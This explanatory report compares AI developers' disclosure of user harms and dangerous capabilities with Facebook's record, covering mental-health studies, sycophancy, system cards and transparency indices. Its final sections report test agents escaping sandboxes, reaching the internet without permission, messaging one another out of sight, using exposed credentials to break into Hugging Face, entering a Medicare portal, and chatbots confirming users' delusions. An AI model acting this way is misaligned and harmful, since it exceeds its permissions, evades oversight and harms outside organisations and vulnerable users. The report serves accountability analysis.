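A model that finds serious flaws in software could help a criminal break into a bank, but the bank's own security team would pay for the same ability. Likewise, a drug company might want a model that can troubleshoot difficult experiments with viruses. When a developer announces that its new model has come close to a danger threshold, customers and investors also learn that the model is powerful, so the developer has some reason to publish the result and perhaps to exaggerate it.

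An AI developer also has reasons not to publicize a high capability score, which may oblige it to add safeguards, delay a release or turn away customers, and may bring regulation. It is probably tempted to overstate both the model's abilities and how well the safeguards contain them. A failed safeguard or a model that lies about its work doesn't appeal to buyers as a high score does, although a company that catches and fixes the lying can present the episode as good engineering.

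Nobody would buy a chatbot because it makes users dependent or feeds their delusions. The company may still benefit from dependence, because dependent users return often, and it can present that benefit more attractively as a number of weekly users. The 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI announced to advertisers include people who find ChatGPT useful and people who may be relying on it too heavily, and the total doesn't show how many are in each group.

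Findings of this kind also create legal risk. On 14 October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had promoted ChatGPT as safe without adequately disclosing that it could reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice or encourage unhealthy relationships (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)). The same consumer-protection approach had already won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has yet tested the states' claims, but an internal study that supported them would help the states' case. Dangerous capabilities also carry legal risk, since the states cited reported cybersecurity incidents as well.

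A developer's willingness to publish alarming results about what its model can do is only weak evidence that it would publish alarming results about its users.

### Hitzig's argument about advertising

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans, as it announced in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked for two years on how the company built and priced its models, resigned the same day. She explained why in a *New York Times* essay, which DT Next also published as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

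The mistakes Hitzig meant were Facebook's broken promises, and she didn't mention its hidden research. Facebook had told its early users that they would control their data and vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook said would give users more control had made private information public. Hitzig blamed an advertising business that rewarded engagement. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow the company's rules, but thought it was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

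She worried most about the material the ads would draw on. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She feared that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect.

This is mostly an argument about incentives, and a fairly strong one. Without ads, a free user who keeps chatting uses computing power that OpenAI has to pay for and brings in no direct revenue. With ads, each further exchange is another chance to earn money. That money matters to OpenAI, whose internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). The same article quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling"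 in 2024.

The incentive has grown since Hitzig left. By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of ads each American user saw per hour more than doubled between April and late July (Sheena, *OpenAI lays out ad-credit policies*, 2026).

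Hitzig's evidence that OpenAI had already given in to such pressure was weaker. She cited reports that the company was optimising for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering, as well as psychiatrists' accounts of "chatbot psychosis" and allegations that ChatGPT had reinforced suicidal thoughts. All of this predates the ads, so it isn't evidence of their effects. If the reports were right, OpenAI wanted people to return every day even when most of its revenue came from subscriptions, and dropping the ads would not remove that motive.

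Haugen left Facebook with thousands of pages of documents, whereas Hitzig's essay contained no internal study or figure. The closest Hitzig came to the subject of the Facebook Papers was to say that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". If so, OpenAI failed to look for harm, which is hard to prove from outside. One employee's impression is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that this happened.

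### What OpenAI answered, and what it did next

OpenAI does not seem to have replied to her directly, and it did not respond to Scripps News's request for comment. A few days before she resigned, Altman had defended the ads in response to a Super Bowl campaign by OpenAI's rival Anthropic that mocked the idea of advertising in chatbots. He called the campaign dishonest and said OpenAI wanted to bring AI to "billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions" (Information Age, *OpenAI criticised as ads arrive in ChatGPT*, 2026).

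Hitzig had already accepted that ads could pay for wider access. She doubted that a company's published principles would bind it, and proposed a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding authority over how OpenAI could use conversations for advertising. She also suggested charging business customers more to subsidise free users, or placing users' data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to serve them. OpenAI's principles, published in January in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), include no outside oversight. OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers and that conversations will stay private from advertisers, and says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

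Events since then partly support Hitzig. In January and February OpenAI said that during the test it would keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health. In April it changed its policy so that conversations seeking medical, legal or financial advice were "no longer categorically blocked from ads by default", according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. A spokesperson said such ads would appear only in limited circumstances, such as general questions about diet or budgeting. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules between March and August, although ads remained barred from conversations about mental and personal health. OpenAI also began accepting ads from some American hospitals, as AdExchanger's *Healthcare Ads Are Coming To ChatGPT* describes.

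These changes didn't break a permanent promise, because OpenAI had tied the restriction to the test period. In October it still said that ads did not influence answers and that it did not share conversations with advertisers (Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*). It did remove a sentence from its shopping guide saying that partnerships did not influence which products ChatGPT listed. AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* calls the view that the removal makes room for paid influence "cynical", and the new wording alone doesn't prove it.

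The promise about time spent matters most for emotional reliance. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody outside OpenAI can see what its engineers are trying to increase, whereas a user can see whether an ad carries a label. OpenAI did not repeat the promise when it went through its principles again in February, or include it in the list of what "will always remain true", though leaving it out does not amount to withdrawing it.

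In March OpenAI wrote that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". It did not define the metrics or give any numbers, so outsiders could not assess this favourable internal result about its users. Trust is also an odd measure of the harm Hitzig feared, because a person manipulated by an ad may trust the chatbot as much as before.

### How far the comparison holds

AI developers can fairly object that they already publish far more safety testing than Facebook did. They release system cards without being prompted by a leak or a letter from the Senate, and often include results that make their own models look bad. Some have also built their public identity on warning about AI. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over concerns about how it was governed, presents itself as putting safety first and would lose a lot if it were caught hiding a danger.

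Competitors may also help bring risks to light. Zuckerberg complained in 2021 that companies that kept quiet about harms did better than Facebook. In 2026, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial about a risk in a competitor's product, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, publicly asked how users could trust an assistant that carries ads (NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Quits Over Ads, Warns ChatGPT Heading Down Facebook Path*). However, competitors are less likely to raise a problem they share, and Information Age reported that Google was planning ads for its own chatbot, Gemini.

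This record deserves credit for model evaluations, but it is less reassuring about research on users, which system cards mostly leave out. A reputation for safety may even make it more awkward for a company to admit that its customers are being harmed.

The private findings most like Instagram's would come from unpublished studies of how heavy chatbot use affects teenagers or people in distress, especially studies that match survey answers to conversation logs. Only the company can run these studies, mostly after the product is in use. The results would rarely help an attacker, and bad ones would cost the company money. Developers have published some research on wellbeing, however.

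Tests of unreleased AI models are as private as Facebook's internal research was, but Facebook is a poor guide to them. Developers may have good security reasons to withhold the details, and the people at risk may never have used the product. A teenager can notice that Instagram makes her feel worse and tell someone, but if a model that only its developer can use has learned to get around its controls, people outside the company may have no sign of it until it causes damage.

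## What have AI developers published about chatbot users' mental health?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published research on their users' wellbeing, some of it based on conversation logs. Most of it appeared between March 2025 and April 2026. It ranges from a month-long experiment with volunteers to estimates of how many ChatGPT users are suicidal in a given week.

### Heavy use and loneliness

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two linked papers. For one of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling a user by a pet name. To protect users' privacy, a language model acting as a *classifier* sorted the conversations, and no person read them.

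The team compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Even among the power users, who numbered about 6,000, most rarely or never showed a given sign of emotion. A small group showed such signs regularly, and a few people in that group showed them in more than half of their conversations.

Both groups also received a survey in November 2024, and 4,076 people answered. Only a minority thought of ChatGPT as a friend. The researchers could match answers to the classifiers' results for about 400 respondents, and among them, those who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations. Facebook had also matched survey answers to usage data in 2021, with far more people. OpenAI's respondents were volunteers, and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started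 on phones.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one way of talking to it (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one kind of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice), which made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

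By the end of the month, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes. After the researchers adjusted for usage time, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, but this advantage faded with longer use.

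More worryingly, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the trial, saw less of others and depended more on the chatbot. The trial was randomised, but this result is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic and let people choose how long to talk. Participants who started with less social contact also tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was −0.22, so differences in time would account for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

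The trial also included very little heavy use. The average participant spent about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, far below someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours every night. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, and if those who were doing badly dropped out more often, the results would look too good.

According to a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI's safety researchers took one practical idea from the study, to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break, but weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Three employees said some at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. OpenAI had looked for a problem and published its findings,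 but if the employees are right, it failed to act on them promptly.

Anthropic's first large study of the subject, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), followed in June. The company's researchers used classifiers on about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and counted 2.9% as emotional, a category that included requests for personal advice, coaching and counselling. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) described the report as the company's first formal acknowledgment of such use.

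Anthropic found that users' language became slightly more positive between the start and end of a conversation, and took this as a sign that Claude generally doesn't reinforce negative emotions. This is weak evidence because people often begin by describing a problem, as Anthropic noted, and someone whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed may sound delighted. The researchers excluded delusions and extreme use from the study and did not follow individual users, so they could not study dependency. If Claude's emotional conversations are as concentrated in a small group of people as ChatGPT's were, an average over all conversations could easily miss harm to that group.

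### How many users are in crisis

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many people show signs of serious distress in their conversations with ChatGPT. The percentages below are from that publication. The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure Altman gave that month. PolitiFact made the same calculation for the first two rows.

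| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added together, because one person may show several signs. A weekly rate isn't enough to calculate how many people are affected in a year, because the yearly total also depends on how many of the same people are counted each week. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

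Alongside these numbers, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's responses had improved after an update to GPT-5, the model behind it at the time. OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in conversations about suicide and severe mental illness, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. It did not give the starting rates. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad responses.

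OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is partly a matter of professional opinion.

Automated tests showed a larger difference. On hard conversations about delusions and other severe symptoms, the updated model met OpenAI's standard 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built these tests around cases its models were getting wrong, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary conversations. Even so, publishing the 27% figure was a considerable admission about a model that had been in use since August.

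OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. System cards would then regularly include results on how models respond to people in distress, but not on how those people fare.

### Why rare cases are hard to count

Suppose that 150 out of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and that a classifier catches 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It flags 135 of the 150 true cases. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,850 people, or about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,130 people flagged, only about 12% are true cases, so counting every flag as a true case would make the problem look more than seven times as common as it is.

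A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct its estimate for them, but a small mistake in those rates can change the result greatly. If the company assumes a specificity of 99% and the true figure is 98.9%, it will estimate about 260 cases per 100,000 instead of 150. If the true figure is 99.1%, it will estimate about 40. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in specificity therefore changes the estimate more than sixfold.

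OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote, comparing its system to a medical test for a rare disease and saying it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. It did not publish the system's sensitivity or specificity, or the number of conversations it had examined. If 0.15% is the share of users the system flagged, the system must be much more specific than the one in the example, which would flag over 1%. If OpenAI corrected the figure for the system's errors, it would have needed to know the error rates very precisely.

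The true number could also be higher, because some people who are planning suicide never mention it to a chatbot and others hint at it in ways that a classifier misses. "More than a million people a week" is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's estimate, but neither the company nor its critics can treat it as a head count.

The same problem makes changes in the figure hard to interpret. If next year's figure is 0.10%, fewer people may be in distress, or OpenAI may have improved its classifier. OpenAI has warned that later measurements may not be directly comparable with these. A company could avoid much of this problem by running the old classifier alongside the new one for a month and publishing both results.

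### Conversations that mislead users

The June 2025 study had left out delusions. Researchers at Anthropic and two outside institutions studied them in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), using 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgment or leading them to act against their values. Their classifiers rated each conversation from "none" to "severe".

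Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users that government agencies or relatives really were conspiring against them, or agreed that they were prophets. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

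These rates count conversations, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's shares of weekly users. They also mostly measure the potential for harm, but in 0.048% of conversations users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it. In another 0.018%, users had done something they seemed to regret, such as sending a message Claude wrote, and one typical comment was "it wasn't me".

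Sharma and colleagues thought the true rates of actual harm were probably higher, since few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. Their reasoning covers missed cases, but false alarms could make the measured rates too high. They reported that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a human rates "moderate" and the classifier rates "severe" still counts as a success.

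The paper also reported a trend that was awkward for Anthropic. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, potentially disempowering ones became more common, especially after May 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers could not isolate a cause. Perhaps more vulnerable people had started giving feedback, or users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

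Users also gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than conversations in general, even when someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. Anthropic, like its competitors, uses people's preferences to train its models. The researchers tested one of the scoring systems used in this training on 360 artificial conversations and found that it neither discouraged nor strongly encouraged disempowering answers. Anthropic published these findings even though they could make it look bad.

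Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) measured *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked what to do in their personal lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained new models on artificial conversations about relationships. In a test built from real conversations where earlier versions had flattered people, Claude Opus 4.7 did so about half as often as Opus 4.6 when the subject was relationships. Anthropic said it could not be sure the new training was responsible, because much else had changed between the two versions. The graders were also Claude models, so an outside check would be useful.

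### What outsiders still lack

Other companies seem to have said less about their users. For *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) reviewed the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek around the end of 2025. Google described tests for child safety and harmful content. The reviewers found no self-harm policy on the website of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and little in its technical documents about protecting individual users. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had a policy on self-harm, but its technical documents did not mention users' rights or welfare.

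Aaronson and Moreno mainly looked for policies and safeguards, so their review can't show that Google or xAI has never published a study of users. It also didn't cover Meta or Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters and companions.

OpenAI and Anthropic provided much more, but there were still large gaps in what they released with the studies described here.

| What outsiders would need | OpenAI | Anthropic |
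|---|---|---|
| Trends over time | A single set of estimates in October 2025 | One year of conversations that users had rated |
| Results by model version | Tests of responses, no rates of distress among users | Tests of responses, no rates of distress among users |
| Results by age | None with the October estimates | None (users must be 18 or over) |
| Measuring instruments | Classifier prompts for the March study, no error rates for October | Classifier prompts and some validation results |
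| Conversations from ordinary users | None | None |
| Users' wellbeing after a safeguard changed | None | None |

Having only one estimate from OpenAI is a particular problem because ChatGPT has grown so much. At the estimated rate, 1.8 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users would now show signs of suicidal planning each week. A single estimate can't show whether the rate has since risen or fallen.

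Phang and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both put their classifier prompts online, and Anthropic included its definitions and prompts in an appendix to the June 2025 study. This is useful because a competitor could run the same classifiers on its own logs, and university researchers could try them on chats that volunteers have donated. But outsiders still can't check how the classifiers performed on the original conversations.

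Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, published an essay in the *New York Times* the day after the October estimates appeared, as Raicu noted in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. According to Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*, he argued that OpenAI was not doing enough about users' mental health crises and wanted the company to publish evidence of its progress instead of asking people to trust it. Adler had left before most of these events, but his argument doesn't depend on inside knowledge. A claimed reduction of 65% means little to a reader who can't see the original rate or check whether the improvement lasted.

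The developers have two main reasons for caution, privacy and uncertainty. Privacy justifies not publishing the chats, but it makes some research harder. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study trends using conversations that people had rated. Phang and colleagues noted that OpenAI lacked basic information about ChatGPT users, such as their gender. But a company that can estimate the number of suicidal users in one week can presumably publish that estimate every month, for each model.

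When developers are uncertain about an estimate, publishing it with its error rates is better than publishing nothing. They can reasonably worry that people will misread a rough estimate, as many did with Instagram's "one in three teen girls", but they can publish the sample size and any conditions alongside it.

It is harder to show whether safeguards help people, because few ethics boards would let a developer randomly withhold one that might prevent a suicide. Phang and colleagues also thought that users should know about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and agree to take part. A developer could instead introduce a change in some countries a few weeks before others, or ask consenting users how they were doing a month later. In its April 2026 study, Anthropic suggested following up with people who had asked Claude for guidance.

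### What prompted the releases

The March 2025 papers seem to have been largely OpenAI's own initiative. The company began collecting the data in late 2024, before the best-known lawsuits over users' deaths, and published results that reflected poorly on heavy use of its product. Anthropic's June 2025 and January 2026 studies also had no obvious outside trigger, although both appeared as public concern about chatbots and mental health was growing.

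OpenAI was under much more pressure by October 2025. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide had sued it in August, and it faced a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into child safety. The timing suggests this pressure affected what OpenAI published and when, but doesn't prove it, since the company had been working with clinicians for several months and the publication was tied to a model update.

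In both the October release and Anthropic's April 2026 study, the company disclosed a problem once it also had an improvement to report. This may be innocent, since researchers often fix a problem before writing up the work. But if companies wait until they have a fix, the public will learn late, or never, about the problems they can't solve. The January 2026 paper is the best evidence against the suspicion that companies wait, because in it Anthropic reported an unexplained rise in risky conversations without claiming to have stopped it.

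Overall, this record is better than Facebook's. Facebook gave senators its two Instagram slide decks only after a newspaper had them, while OpenAI and Anthropic published unfavourable results without a leak and described their methods in enough detail for outsiders to criticise. The improvement is smaller than this comparison suggests, because Facebook also published some of its research. It made its 2019 survey on "problematic use" public but kept the slides on teenage girls internal.

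Teenagers are also largely missing from the AI companies' studies. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial were 40 years old on average, Anthropic's service is for adults, and OpenAI did not break down its October estimates by age. The 2025 publications do not show whether OpenAI has surveyed teenage ChatGPT users and matched their answers to their conversations.

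## What do AI developers disclose about dangerous capabilities and incidents?

AI developers mostly use system cards to report their tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. In 2026 the public also learned that AI *agents* (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) had broken into the systems of real organisations during developers' tests. Some developers disclosed the break-ins within days of finding out, while others left somebody else to disclose them.

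### What a system card contains

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists capability evaluations, the model's uses, safeguards and internal governance among what developers already describe in their model cards. The capability results usually include scores on public benchmarks. Two common ones are RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. Outsiders watch these scores because a model that does well on these benchmarks might be able to speed up the development of its successors.

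Anthropic disclosed a lot about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 but kept from general release because of its hacking ability. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic published benchmark results and reported a large jump in that ability. It also wrote that staff had used the model widely late in its development and were on average four times as productive with it. Before giving staff wide access, Anthropic had spent 24 hours testing whether the model was *misaligned*, meaning inclined to pursue goals its developer didn't intend.

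OpenAI reports the same kinds of benchmark results. One of its cards describes its mini and nano models as smaller, faster variants of its flagship models, which helps outsiders guess what safety training the smaller models received. OpenAI has also explained how it monitors its internal coding agents for misaligned behaviour. It has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to debug the training of new versions of Codex.

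Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) thought Anthropic had solid tests of whether its models could do AI research alone or scheme against their developers. But they rated OpenAI's risk assessment slightly higher than Anthropic's overall, because OpenAI ran a broader range of tests and used outside testers.

### What the developer decides

A developer chooses which tests to run, which results to report and how much of the method to explain. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts. If testers allow ten attempts and count the task as solved when any of them works, the score rises to about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰, assuming independent attempts). Both scores are accurate, and the higher one may be a better guide to what a patient attacker could do, but readers can't interpret either without knowing how many attempts the model had. Scores can also differ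 by a similar amount depending on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, which is harder to summarise in a number.

The developer also decides when to publish. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely during its development, so any danger from that use began before outsiders could read about the model.

Some developers publish very little. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reported that xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, shared no information about their models' risks or the steps they took to reduce them. The main visible consequence for xAI in the two indices was low marks. It later published a fuller safety framework, as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including no data on AI research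 ability, and found no procedure that tied a dangerous test result to a decision about release. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F.

### How outsiders score disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

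These scores cover much more than safety. Companies lose points for saying too little about their training data or environmental impact, so a low total isn't direct evidence that a company is hiding dangerous findings. An average can also fall because less open companies have joined the list. The team scored OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which are now old models.

The scores depend partly on who prepares each company's report. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. The index team compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. In the 2024 edition, developers' reports gave new information on about 17 indicators per company. Taking part can therefore raise a score considerably, and companies seem willing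 to release some information just because they are asked.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open. The gap was widest on how companies built their models, where the four business suppliers earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine. Four companies are a small sample, but the result fits the earlier point about Instagram. Its paying customers had little reason to ask about harm to teenagers, whereas a bank that buys an AI model has lawyers who will ask for documents.

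The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies using expert judgment instead of a checklist. For the July 2026 edition of its ratings, seven reviewers read evidence on 37 indicators and graded nine companies in six areas. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

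Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D−. Only one of the ten indicators in this area is directly about reporting serious incidents. Companies earn credit on another indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on a third for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence, which has little to do with releasing findings.

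The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By then, models from Anthropic and Google had broken into real companies during tests, but neither developer had noticed, so an index of what companies publish could not have included these break-ins.

### Models that never get a card

Developers normally publish a card when they release a model, so they may publish nothing about a model they keep for internal use. An internal OpenAI research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. One of the three Anthropic models that broke into outside systems was also for internal research only.

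Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on internally deployed models every 90 days, or sooner if their use changes significantly. The full proposal covers capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Four disclosures would come first, because the researchers think these offer the most benefit for the least trouble:

- what worrying behaviour the developer monitors for, and how it plans to respond
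- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted assessors would get the sensitive details. This would extend what companies already do, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each published some of this information voluntarily.

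The researchers concede that disclosure has several drawbacks. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, competitors might speed up their own. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Regular benchmark tests take computing power and care, although developers already run many of them for public releases. A company that must publish its findings may also prefer not to examine its own practices too closely, the same problem economists identified with mandatory disclosure of product tests.

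Charnock and colleagues do not estimate how much staff time reporting would take. They accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, though METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since examined internal models at four developers. Charnock and colleagues seem optimistic in thinking that companies have only weak incentives to mislead. That view assumes a company's written record would later expose misleading reports, but a record written entirely by the company may not contain the evidence a critic would need.

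The proposal might also not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It applies to models that do "privileged tasks" for the developer, such as AI research or producing training data. OpenAI's agents were being tested, so a company could argue that it didn't apply to them. The researchers say that recent internal incidents would be useful to disclose, but they left them out of both the table of example disclosures and the list of four priorities.

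### The 2026 incidents

| Developer and those affected | Event | Developer knew | Victim or government told | Public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
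| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta: outside systems | – | Probably late July | – | 5 August | Meta |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | By 18 September | 18 September | *Wall Street Journal* |

Meta's row has the least detail. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* mentions Meta's case only in passing, without dates, as another that began with a fault in tests set up by Irregular, an Israeli startup that assesses AI models. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular said it notified all "relevant labs" in late July. If Meta was among them, it disclosed its case publicly within about two weeks.

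### Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the attack.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the delay from the attack itself, but most of those days passed before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, which linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day. Drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) added in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when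 it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked.

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew, but it had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages. A June alert also failed to stop the testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. This is the second of the four ways a finding can get lost, because the information existed inside the company but did not reach the people who needed it. An outside reporting rule would have helped little at that stage unless it also required the team to tell somebody senior.

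OpenAI released its account in stages. Its first post, on 21 July, blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described how OpenAI promised a technical report on 24 July without giving a date. A week after the first post, OpenAI (2026) added that the pre-release model was a research prototype, not a future product, and that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services. It published the technical report on 26 August.

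That 37-page report included unflattering findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with one of them, OpenAI's admission that it had missed several signs of trouble. OpenAI had also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). The warnings from May and June fell outside that period, so readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew and when.

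The July post also shows how a developer can advertise a model while admitting a failure. OpenAI wrote that the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. The passage also had a legitimate purpose, because defenders needed to know what the agents could do.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent reached files that were not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, later called the impact "relatively minor".

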